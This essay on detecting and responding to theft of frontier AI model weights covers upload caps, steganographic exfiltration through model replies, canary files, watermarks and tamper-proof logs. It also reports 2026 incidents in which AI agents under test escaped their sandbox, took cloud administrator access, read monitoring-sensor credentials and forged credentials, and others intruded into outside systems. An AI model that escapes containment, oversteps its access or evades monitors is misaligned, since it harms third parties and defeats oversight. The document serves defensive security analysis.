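The eight known leaks and insider cases since 2022 leave out thefts that nobody noticed, so they give a distorted picture of the thieves. Suppose there had been 100 careless thefts, 80 of which were discovered, and 100 careful ones, five of which were discovered. Careless thieves would make up 94 per cent of the known cases but only half of the real ones. A developer that designed its monitoring around the known cases would get better at catching careless thieves, whom it was already likely to catch.

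Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If the first batch has 50 fish and the second has 40, 10 of them marked, the lake probably contains about 200 fish (50 × 40 / 10). In principle, an analyst could estimate undiscovered thefts the same way, treating the thefts that companies discovered themselves as the first batch and those that outsiders discovered as the second.

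The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but some thefts are harder to discover than others. Imagine 200 thefts, half careless and half careful. Companies and outsiders each independently discover 60 per cent of the careless thefts and 5 per cent of the careful ones. Each group's list then contains 65 thefts, and on average about 36 appear on both. The formula gives 65 × 65 / 36.25, or about 117 thefts. That estimate is about 83 too low, and almost all of the missing thefts are careful ones.

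The lists are not independent in practice either. An outside tip can make a company search its records, as happened at Google, so the same theft ends up on both lists. This extra overlap makes the estimate too low. No leading developer has publicly confirmed a state theft of frontier weights, so for those thefts both lists are empty, and the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate.

### Measuring d with staged intrusions

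A developer can measure part of d by paying testers to try to copy a large decoy file from the systems that hold the weights, without telling the staff on duty that a test is under way. The developer then records how many attempts the staff recognised, and how quickly.

Catching every attempt is only weak evidence of a low miss rate when there are few attempts. If staff missed 26 per cent of attempts in the long run, they would still catch ten out of ten about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate after ten catches in ten attempts is therefore about 26 per cent. To lower that bound to 5 per cent, the developer would need 59 attempts without a miss, and to lower it to 1 per cent, it would need 299. If staff miss one of the ten attempts, the bound rises to about 39 per cent.

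With a miss rate of 26 per cent, the chance of detecting a theft, d, is 74 per cent, and finding no evidence lowers a prior of 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. This is reassuring only about attackers who resemble the testers. A state might use a flaw that no vendor knows about, bribe an administrator or spend a year copying the file in small pieces, and few developers would pay testers to do the same. Ten attempts by one team along one route also provide less evidence about d than ten independent attempts, since staff who recognise the first will probably recognise the rest.

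A cautious developer would therefore apply the measured d only to the kind of thief it had tested. In the earlier example, it could use d to revise the 5 per cent chance of an ordinary theft, but the 15 per cent chance of a state theft would barely change. A bad test result is informative about both groups, however, because staff who miss half of the attempts by hired testers are unlikely to do better against a state.

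### What Anthropic and OpenAI noticed in 2026

Two episodes in 2026 resembled staged intrusions, although neither company designed them to measure detection. In October Cathedral, a security start-up founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the agents got in through sales, human resources and IT software made by other companies, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

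Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic said the researchers had earlier spent several days trying to break into its software directly and had failed. If so, the result depended on the route the attackers chose, and a test that covered only the direct attempts would have made Anthropic's defences look much stronger than they were.

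Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The statement does not give the time of the first alert or the share of the activity that the monitoring missed. The test could count as a success, because an alert came before the report, or as a failure, because the agents had already reached internal messages. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not disclosing all of its testing, which suggests that Anthropic's records showed activity missing from Cathedral's report. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data.

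Anthropic says that the agents never reached model weights. Because the company guards the weights with extra controls, we can learn little from the episode about how likely it is to notice someone copying them. The episode does show a weakness in using friendly testers, which is that they report what they have done. Anthropic knew what to look for in its logs once Cathedral had told it about the intrusion, which a thief would not have done.

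OpenAI's episode was an accident. In July its AI agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test, broke out of their test environment and into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They also got into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company's technical report on what its staff had seen, and when:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
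|---|---|---|
| About a month before June 27 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going on the internet without permission | Did not stop the behaviour |
| June 27 | A security monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff decided the test could continue |
| July 19 | Agents used a recently disclosed flaw to take over a machine, then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud | Disclosed the wider incident two days later |

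OpenAI's tool raised its June 27 alert 22 days before the agents took over part of the company's cloud. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The alert made little difference because the people who read it misjudged how serious it was, much as Google's investigator did with Ding. A developer that measured only whether its software raised an alert would still have counted it as a success.

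On July 19 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Axios does not report that the agents used these credentials to hide. A human intruder with the same credentials might have tried to switch off the sensors or send them false data, so one break-in could have disabled several alarms at once. The same day, another OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

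OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their tests, so the episode is a poor guide to what a spy would do. It probably also gives too favourable an estimate of d, because a spy would have tried harder to stay hidden.

OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. On July 23 it began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, which showed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and another had scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic already had the transcripts but hadn't searched them for this problem, so on July 22 it could have honestly said that it had no indications of such intrusions.

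### What "we have no indications" asserts

After the conference-room arrest, OpenAI said it had no indications of access to model weights. That would be true if investigators had searched complete records and found nothing, but also if they had not started searching or if the relevant logs no longer existed.

If the probability of theft was 20 per cent before a search, and the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding a theft, a clean result lowers that probability to 2.4 per cent. If the search had only a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls to just over 18 per cent. In both cases, outsiders are told only that no evidence was found. To judge that statement, they would need to know which systems the investigators searched, how far back the logs went and whether the same kind of search had found staged intrusions. Even a thorough inquiry can fail if it starts from a wrong assumption,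 as happened when German inquiries repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure.

"Nobody accessed the weights" is a stronger claim than "we found no evidence that anyone accessed the weights", because an undetected intruder could make it false. A company can support the stronger claim for a known intruder by tracing that person's activity through its systems, but it would find it much harder to show that there was no intruder it didn't know about.

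Silence should also reassure outsiders less than it reassures the developer, since a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the breach of its staff forum. If a developer would notice 30 per cent of thefts and disclose half of those, the public would learn of only 15 per cent, which is its value of d. Silence then lowers the public's estimate of the chance of theft from 20 to 17.5 per cent, while the developer's falls to 15 per cent.

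### Where the prior comes from

The result also depends on p, which nobody can measure directly but which can be estimated by breaking it into parts. Suppose three states are capable of stealing the weights, each has a 50 per cent chance of making a serious attempt, and an attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Each state then has a 15 per cent chance of having stolen them, and the chance that at least one has is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. If each state has only a 20 per cent chance of trying and a 10 per cent chance of success, that chance falls to about 6 per cent. All these inputs are invented, but none is absurd. The calculation also treats the states as independent, although a weakness that lets one in may well let in the others.

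Better information would narrow the range. Security reviews and staged intrusions help estimate how likely a theft attempt is to succeed. A state has less reason to try as the gap between frontier models and free ones narrows. Past espionage against other industries can also help, but the record of known cases is incomplete for the reasons already given.

Experts differ partly because they have seen different evidence. Someone who knows of state attacks that never became public, as many of RAND's interviewees did, has reason to use a higher p and a lower d than someone who reads only the press. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, so they have to decide how much to trust the person who cites it.

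Other disagreements are about what the question means. "Has anyone stolen this developer's weights?" could refer to any model the developer has ever trained or only to its best current one. The theft of an old model from a customer's server would count only under the first reading.

A developer may also count the lack of evidence twice if it uses an expert's estimate as the prior. An expert who puts the chance of theft at 10 per cent because "we would have heard by now" has already taken the lack of evidence into account, and the formula would lower that figure again for the same reason. The developer should therefore ask experts to estimate the chance of theft from the attackers and the defences alone, without considering whether anyone has found signs of it.

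Even if the experts avoid this mistake and agree on d, finding no evidence does little to bring their estimates closer. With a d of 30 per cent, the estimate of 39 per cent falls to 31 per cent, and the estimate of 6 per cent falls to 4 per cent. The first expert still considers theft about seven times as likely as the second does.

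## What can a developer prepare so that a theft would show?

A developer can raise its chance of noticing a theft, which makes finding no evidence more reassuring. Most of the measures that do this must be in place before the theft. Limits on outgoing data, decoy files and well-kept logs can reveal the copying itself, so they can expose even a state that never shows the model to anyone. Identifying marks and sealed records help only if somebody later finds the copy.

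### How a cap slows a theft

An alarm for sudden large transfers might catch a fast theft but would probably miss a slow one. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief can copy out a one-terabyte model in about 2.2 hours, perhaps before anyone can respond. If the thief spreads the transfer over 90 days, it needs only about 1 megabit per second, roughly as much as a video call.

A cap on outgoing data prevents a fast theft even if nobody recognises the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes by that route. Under a cap, the thief has to stay longer, which gives the developer more time to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the thief faces the same chance of detection, p, every day. The chance of escaping notice for T days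 is then (1 − p)^T. The table uses an invented p of 1 per cent.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take 1 terabyte | Chance of detection | Time if compressed 16-fold | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.1% | 8 minutes | Almost zero |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 10% | 15 hours | 0.6% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 63% | 6 days | 6% |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2.7 years | Over 99.9% | 63 days | 47% |

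A slow theft may also end with an outdated model, because free models are only months behind the best commercial ones. If a thief needed 100 days to copy a newly released model, a free download might be just as good by the time the copy was complete.

The last two columns show why the developer should allow for a compressed copy when setting the cap. Brown and colleagues report compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights 16-fold. After some retraining, it scored 54.9 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 56.5 for the original. Compressing a model with 7 billion weights about tenfold lowered its score much more, from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, although the researchers retrained it on far less text. Assuming 16-fold compression may therefore be too pessimistic for a frontier model, but nobody has published a test on one.

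The formula also assumes that each day brings an independent chance of detecting the thief. If the monitoring can't detect the thief's method on the first day, it probably can't on the hundredth either, and the true chance of detection would be lower than the table shows.

The main difficulty with an upload cap is that a commercial service has to send replies to its customers. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggested a way to shrink those replies. The strong model sits in an inner data centre, and an outer one holds a weaker model that the developer could accept losing. Because the weaker model can predict much of the strong model's output, the inner data centre need only send corrections. The post gave a 25 per cent chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least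 be a useful line of defence.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the company's own caps "preliminary" and gives no figures for them. Anthropic expected to lower the caps over time until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It also said that introducing the caps had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intrusions.

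A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory stick, or from stealing a copy on a partner's servers that the cap doesn't cover. The cap also has to apply to the total sent from all servers, because if 10,000 servers can each send 100 megabytes unnoticed, together they can send the whole terabyte.

### Checking replies for hidden weights

A busy service may send so much text that someone could steal the weights even under a strict cap on outgoing data. An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of its replies, a technique called steganography, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed a check for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. One member of the team works at Anthropic.

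They distinguish fast leaks, which finish before people can intervene, from intermediate and slow ones. An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, so staff may be able to stop it. A slow leak takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. Their check is meant to force the thief to choose between a slow leak and a high risk of detection.

The check works because a model's replies are almost repeatable. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Another computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token, although rounding differences between machines change about 2 per cent of tokens.

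The developer records every prompt, reply and seed. A separate server then takes a random sample of replies and calculates how likely an honest run would have been to produce each token. It flags unlikely tokens and treats them as more serious if the model ranked them low. This takes much less computation than generating the replies did, because the server can process a finished reply all at once instead of token by token.

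A thief who wants to avoid being flagged by the check can hide data only at points where an honest run could have produced more than one token. If 2 per cent of tokens have two plausible choices, each of those can carry one bit, so a 500-token reply can hide about 10 bits. Without the check, each token could carry about 16 bits, and the same reply could hide about 8,000 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts. For the largest, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical capacity. If a service sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model through its replies would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A real theft would probably be slower still, because this limit assumes the thief's accomplice knows the seeds and the model's exact probabilities.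 But it also assumes the thief can't compress the weights, and 16-fold compression would shrink 200 days to less than two weeks.

The developer needs to check only a small share of replies. If 1 per cent of them contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. False alarms are a bigger problem. The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate below 1 per cent, while the main text gives 0.01 per cent. If 0.01 per cent of tokens were falsely flagged, about 5 per cent of 500-token replies without hidden data would contain a flagged token, compared with nearly all of them at 1 per cent. The developer would therefore have to look for users or machines with unusually many flags, and the paper does not specify how to combine the flags.

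The check also fails if the intruder can alter the records, predict which replies the server will sample, or take over the checking server. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design in which a separate device records all traffic passing through it, so the check does not rely on the data centre's own hardware. Neither design would detect an employee copying a backup. Rinberg and colleagues thank one person for lessons from putting their scheme into practice, but they do not name a developer that uses it.

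### Decoys among the model files

A developer can prepare decoys, which security engineers call canaries. Nobody has a legitimate reason to read a decoy, so a single read is worth investigating. An extra read of the real weights looks normal because servers and researchers read them all the time.

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a prototype in which an engineer adds a hidden instruction to a model file and leaves the file in a private store as a decoy. When somebody loads it, their computer looks up a unique internet address, which alerts the engineer. The decoy needs almost no maintenance and rarely causes false alarms. But it works only in Pickle, a file format that can run code when a program opens it, and NVIDIA prefers safer formats. It also can't send an alert from a computer with no internet connection. A developer could avoid both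 problems by having its storage system raise an alarm whenever anyone reads the decoy.

How often a canary works depends on how the intruder chooses files. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for decoy passwords that applies equally to files. If an intruder picks one item at random from m real ones and k decoys, the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the alarm fails. With nine real files, three decoys and a β of 10 per cent, the chance is 22.5 per cent. An intruder who copies everything will certainly touch a decoy, but one who first watches which files the servers load can avoid them all. Canaries are therefore most useful against outsiders exploring an unfamiliar network, and least useful against engineers who work with the weights every day. Anthropic says it uses honeypots, or decoy systems, but not whether any of them contain fake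 weights.

### A different mark in each copy

A developer can put a different mark in each copy it distributes, so that a leaked copy would show who had received it. The leaked LLaMA files did not identify their recipient. These marks can be in the weights themselves, unlike the planted marks described earlier, which show up in a model's replies.

Brown and colleagues wrote a 128-bit message into one layer of a model, recording when and where the copy was made. They added error-correcting bits and encoded the result as tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. This took a tenth of a second on one chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole message. That is very little training compared with the 700 billion tokens used to turn Llama 2 into Llemma. The researchers also did not test whether a thief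 could deliberately remove the message.

Someone who obtains two copies can easily find the marks by checking which weights differ, and can weaken both marks by averaging the copies. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that simple marks were not enough to trace a leak when several recipients combined their copies. *ZK-Trace* (2026) used marks designed to survive this. It matched a leaked copy to the right record in all 10 trials, but marks meant to withstand two colluding recipients lowered a small model's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, a loss few frontier developers would accept. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that makes combined copies stop working, but it applies to image generators.

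Marks of this kind are most useful against a customer, partner or employee who publishes a copy. Mistral said it had watermarked the model that leaked as Miqu, but did not say whether each customer's copy had its own mark. If a state keeps its copy private, the developer learns nothing from the mark until a defector brings out the part of the file that contains it. Investigators could then use the mark to trace the theft to one server and one date, which might keep them from settling on the wrong suspect, as investigators did with Wen Ho Lee.

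### Logs that outlast the intruder

Google could trace Linwei Ding's uploads back 19 months because it still had the records. Such records take up too little space to justify deleting them sooner. If each of the six million events that Google's software recorded every day took up a kilobyte, a year of them would fill about 2.2 terabytes, little more than one copy of a large model. Customers' conversations, recorded for the check on replies, would take up far more space and raise privacy concerns, so a developer might keep them for a shorter time.

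The logs also have to be stored where an intruder can't change them. xAI says it had such a record of Xuechen Li's copying. OpenAI's agents, however, obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's own monitoring tool. A developer can reduce the risk of tampering by sending logs to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes, and by having different administrators run that storage with different credentials.

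A developer can also make tampering with its records visible by using hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Rinberg and colleagues suggest combining the hashes of all records into a ledger and having other systems keep copies of the hashes they have seen. An intruder would then have to break into all of those systems too in order to rewrite the history without being noticed.

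Logs rarely expose a thief by themselves, but they let a developer investigate a tip years later. They cannot help if nobody recorded the activity, as with the unmonitored agents at Anthropic. Anthropic says it collects security logs centrally, but its report does not state how long it keeps them.

### Fewer copies

Logs are easier to interpret when few people and machines have a reason to read the weights. In Nevo's example of 50 employees with full access, cutting the number to 10 would lower the chance of at least one leak from 64 to 18 per cent. It would also leave fewer people to investigate if a leak occurred.

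Anthropic requires any employee who wants access to model weights to get a second person's approval, use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. The company says this also makes suspicious access easier to detect. These controls slow researchers' work, and if the developer also cuts the number of copies, it has fewer places from which to serve customers. Two employees working together could still evade the approval requirement, as could an intruder who reaches the files without going through the approval system.

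### A sealed record of the model

If a suspicious model turns up, the developer may have to prove that its own came first. For each important version, it can store a dated package containing the embedding table, a sample of other weights, the order of the training texts and any secret prompts with their expected replies. It can then publish the package's hash or deposit it with a trusted outsider. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if the developer later discloses the package, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the package hasn't changed since the hash was published or deposited.

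An examiner needs the original weights, not just a hash of them, to recognise an altered copy of a stolen model, because even a tiny change to the weights produces a completely different hash. Rinberg and colleagues propose a "model ledger" of hashes for every saved version, but it is meant to reveal tampering inside the developer's own systems. No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it keeps a fuller record for comparison with suspected copies.

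The package would cost little to store, but a thief who read the secret prompts could train the model to ignore them. The developer should therefore keep the package offline, away from the weights, and seal the prompts in separate batches so that opening one for a test does not reveal the rest.

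## What should a developer do when theft can be neither confirmed nor ruled out?

A developer that has found no sign of theft may still put the probability of theft at about 15 per cent, as in the earlier example that started from 20 per cent. It can't wait for certainty, because conclusive evidence may take years to arrive or may never arrive.

Companies already act on AI risks that they cannot confirm. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That month Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it acknowledged its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A developer faces the same kind of decision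 when its weights may have been stolen, and a simple rule helps it decide.

### When does a precaution pay for itself?

Call the probability of theft p, the cost of a precaution C, and the loss that it would avert if the theft is real L. The precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C,

or, put another way, when p is higher than C/L. The dollar figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

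Suppose that an intruder who copied the current model would still have a way in and would take the next one too. A $50 million security effort would close that route and avert a loss of $2 billion, so the threshold is 50/2,000, or 2.5 per cent. If the probability of theft is 15 per cent, the effort averts an expected loss of $300 million, six times its cost. Suppose also that rebuilding the whole computing cluster with new hardware would cost $1 billion and avert a further loss of $2 billion. The threshold for rebuilding is 50 per cent, so at 15 per cent the developer should not do it.

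The developer can therefore act without deciding whether the theft happened, and experts don't have to agree on how likely it is. The two experts in the earlier example, who ended up with estimates of 31 and 4 per cent, would both pay for the security effort and reject the rebuild.

L includes only the damage the precaution would prevent, which may be much less than the total damage from the theft. If a theft does $10 billion of damage, and $8 billion of that comes from what the thief does with the copy it already has, better security can prevent at most $2 billion.

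Many precautions are also useful if nobody stole anything. If B is the benefit in that case, the rule becomes

p × L + (1 − p) × B > C.

Suppose the $50 million effort would be worth $40 million even to a developer that had never lost its weights, because it keeps out future intruders. The probability of theft needed to justify the effort then falls from 2.5 to about 0.5 per cent. If the effort would be worth more than $50 million to such a developer, it is justified without an estimate of that probability.

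### What is an investigation worth?

Investigators could search old logs, check the copies held by cloud partners and test suspicious models. For these decisions, their work is worth paying for only if the result could change what the developer does.

If the probability of theft is 15 per cent, the developer would not rebuild its cluster. If it could find out for certain, it would rebuild only in the 15 per cent of cases where the theft was real, gaining $1 billion each time (the $2 billion averted minus the $1 billion cost of rebuilding). Certainty is therefore worth 0.15 × $1 billion, or $150 million. No inquiry gives certainty, but one that finds half of real thefts and produces no false alarms is worth half as much, $75 million.

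The same inquiry has no value for the decision about the $50 million effort, because even if it finds no theft, p falls only to about 8 per cent, well above the 2.5 per cent threshold. The inquiry would have to detect more than 85 per cent of real thefts before a clean result could justify cancelling the effort. So the developer should start the security effort immediately, while the investigators continue their work.

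False alarms quickly reduce the value of an inquiry, because each one would lead to a needless $1 billion rebuild. If the inquiry wrongly reports a theft in 5 per cent of the cases where there was none, its value drops from $75 million to $32.5 million, and at about 9 per cent it is worth nothing. Delay can also make the inquiry worthless. If the benefit of rebuilding shrinks from $2 billion to $1 billion while the investigators work, rebuilding would gain the developer nothing even if they confirmed a theft.

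### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks. A developer can't recall a thief's private copy either.

Getting the file back would not help much either, because a thief who returns a disk or promises to delete the weights may have kept another copy, and nobody can check every machine. In Xuechen Li's case, a judge could bar a named person from competing work until xAI confirmed that its material was gone, but no court could enforce such an order against a foreign ministry.

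What remains is to protect the next model, and to protect the people whom a thief might harm with this one.

| Measure | If nobody stole the weights | If somebody did | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the next model | Keeps out future intruders | May shut out an intruder who is still inside | Staff time and slower research |
| Warning defenders about what the model can do | They fix flaws before similar models spread | They may fix flaws before the thief uses them | Attackers may learn from the warning too |
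| No longer assuming that safeguards on the hosted service contain misuse | Somewhat too cautious a view of the risk | A realistic view of the risk | Little money, but it may hold up releases |
| Delaying training | Useful if the developer improves its security meanwhile | Keeps a better model away from the intruder for a time | Revenue and lead over rivals |
| Telling the government | Officials learn about weaknesses, or chase a theft that never happened | Officials may have intelligence that the developer lacks | Control over who knows, and possible legal duties |

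### Measures that help either way

Anthropic began a large security effort in early April 2026 without reporting any theft. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

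If an engineer costs $1 million a year, three months of work by 150 engineers costs about $37.5 million, not counting the delayed products. That is near the low end of the costs in the earlier example, where even a small p justifies the expense. By early summer, most teams had met the company's criteria for returning to their old work.

Warning defenders is the only measure in the table that can reduce the harm from a copy a thief already has. Before the general release of Mythos 5's capabilities, Anthropic published evidence of the model's skill at cyberattacks and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. A thief can't exploit a software flaw that somebody has fixed, whichever model found it. Defenders need the warning even if there was no theft, because open-weight models are only months behind. The warning can omit the suspected theft, so it need not alert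 the thief.

Developers can drop the assumption about safeguards with almost no effort, but they may find it awkward. Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. It is safe enough for general release because it has a wider set of classifiers, programs that run alongside the model and block dangerous requests. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without the classifiers.

Suppose the hosted service has a 0.1 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster, and an unguarded copy in a thief's hands would have a 2 per cent chance. With p at 15 per cent, the possible theft adds 0.15 × 2, or 0.3 percentage points. The total is about 0.4 per cent, four times the estimate for the hosted service alone. These numbers are invented too, and a government that uses its copy to summarise reports might never cause a disaster. But a developer that is considering release and relies on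 its classifiers to keep the risk low should at least do this calculation.

### Losses that nobody can price

The $2 billion is the least reliable number in these examples. Nobody has seen what a state does with a stolen frontier model, so any estimate of the loss is partly a guess. The developer can partly avoid this problem by dividing the cost by p and asking only whether the loss averted is likely to be larger than the result.

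| Probability of theft | Loss that a $50 million effort must avert | Loss that a $1 billion response must avert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 15 per cent | $333 million | $6.7 billion |
| 40 per cent | $125 million | $2.5 billion |

The middle column is fairly easy to accept for a developer whose next model will cost billions to train. The right-hand column is much harder to accept, and the answer there depends on figures that nobody has.

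Possible catastrophes make the expected damage from a theft especially hard to estimate. A one in 1,000 chance that a stolen model helps to cause $1 trillion of damage adds $1 billion to the estimate, while a one in 100,000 chance adds $10 million. No one can say with confidence which probability is closer to the truth, yet the choice can decide whether a security measure seems worth its cost. It would be a mistake to leave out such harms because they are hard to estimate, but also to let one guess justify any expense. The developer should count only the damage that the proposed measure would prevent. Rebuilding a cluster, for example, does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen.

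Much of the loss would also fall on people outside the company. Suppose they would bear $1.8 billion of the $2 billion in losses averted by the $50 million effort. A company that counted only its own $200 million would act only if the probability of theft were above 25 per cent, rather than 2.5 per cent, so at 15 per cent it would do nothing.

### Forty suspicions, one theft

A developer that follows the rule will usually be responding to a theft that never happened. If the chance of theft were exactly 2.5 per cent each time, it would respond to 40 suspicions for every real theft. The 40 responses would cost $2 billion, the same amount the one useful response would save. But the staff would have carried out 39 unnecessary emergency responses, and would probably take the next suspicion less seriously. Google's investigator and OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed alerts that mattered, though neither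 had been through nearly that many unnecessary responses.

It is better to spend on measures that stay in place, such as a block on outgoing traffic, so that the developer doesn't have to start again each time it suspects theft. Once the first round of work has closed the easiest routes, further work also averts less loss, and a second $50 million effort may no longer be worth its cost.

Temporary measures need a clear condition for ending them. A company that takes engineers off their normal work until it knows whether the weights were stolen may never return them to it, because it may never find out. Anthropic's teams returned when they had met set criteria for their own systems, and a manager can check whether such criteria have been met.

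### Reasons not to look

An inquiry can be worthwhile overall but still bad for the company that pays for it. Take the inquiry worth $75 million, which had a 7.5 per cent chance of finding a theft. If the discovery would cost the company $1.5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the expected cost of looking is 0.075 × $1.5 billion, or $112.5 million. On average, the company is $37.5 million better off if it doesn't examine the logs, and it can still truthfully say that it has no indications of theft.

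This calculation assumes that the theft would otherwise stay hidden. Looking early is more attractive if a defector might later reveal both the theft and the company's choice not to check. A board can also weaken the temptation not to look by scheduling searches in advance, so that starting one doesn't signal suspicion, and by giving the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the share price.

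A company can also unintentionally fail to look for problems. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's outside contractors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the recording of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

The Next Web reports that the company concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It was right to raise it. A developer that learns one of its controls was off for 11 months should lower its estimate of how many thefts it would have noticed, which makes finding no evidence of theft less reassuring.

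### "Assume breach"

When security engineers can't tell whether an intruder is inside a system, their rule is to assume that one is and design each part to withstand attack from the others. Anthropic's 2026 work followed this pattern when it made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating and extended its monitoring of individual machines.

The rule is most justified against capable states, because finding no evidence barely lowers the probability that one of them got in. Even Iran's secret nuclear programme failed to keep intruders out. The rule's internal barriers would also slow two other threats. Anthropic now worries that its own models might break out of its systems, and that someone might misuse its models or others to attack the company from outside.

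A developer can design its security as if an intruder is present without believing that every model has already been stolen. If it put p at 100 per cent, it would have to rebuild its $1 billion cluster for each new model, with no evidence to justify doing so. It might also become careless, because it would see little reason to pay to guard the remaining copies, or to hold back from publishing them, if it believed an enemy already had the weights.

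A state that keeps its stolen copy of the weights secret has not given it to criminal gangs or other governments. Publishing the weights would give them to everyone at once, and if the theft had never happened, the developer would have caused the whole loss itself. Certainty about a theft also creates pressure to find a culprit, as it did in Wen Ho Lee's case, where a real document at least showed that American secrets had leaked.

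So "assume breach" is a good rule for deciding how two servers should communicate, but the developer should base decisions about spending, releases and accusations against employees on its actual estimate of p.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that the delay was not prompted by an incident or by "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying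 that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees out of the teams that build its models. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't punish the company for caution that day, but they might react very differently to a confirmed theft.

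Earlier pauses that year had followed visible problems. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents with its agents, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August. A weight theft may never produce a visible incident, so a developer that pauses only after such incidents might not pause for a theft.

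Amodei's denial reflects what Anthropic knew, and the company could have missed a theft. But whether a theft has already happened hardly matters to the decision to delay, which depends on the chance that somebody steals the next model. That chance could be high even if nobody has ever stolen an earlier one. Any model can be stolen once it has been trained, so delaying training protects the next one for now. But if security is no better in January, the delay will only have postponed the risk.

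Critics thought the delay would achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects more from another of Amodei's commitments, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research on the next. If Anthropic kept to that wait throughout a rapid acceleration of AI progress, it would delay one later milestone by about two weeks and another by about four.

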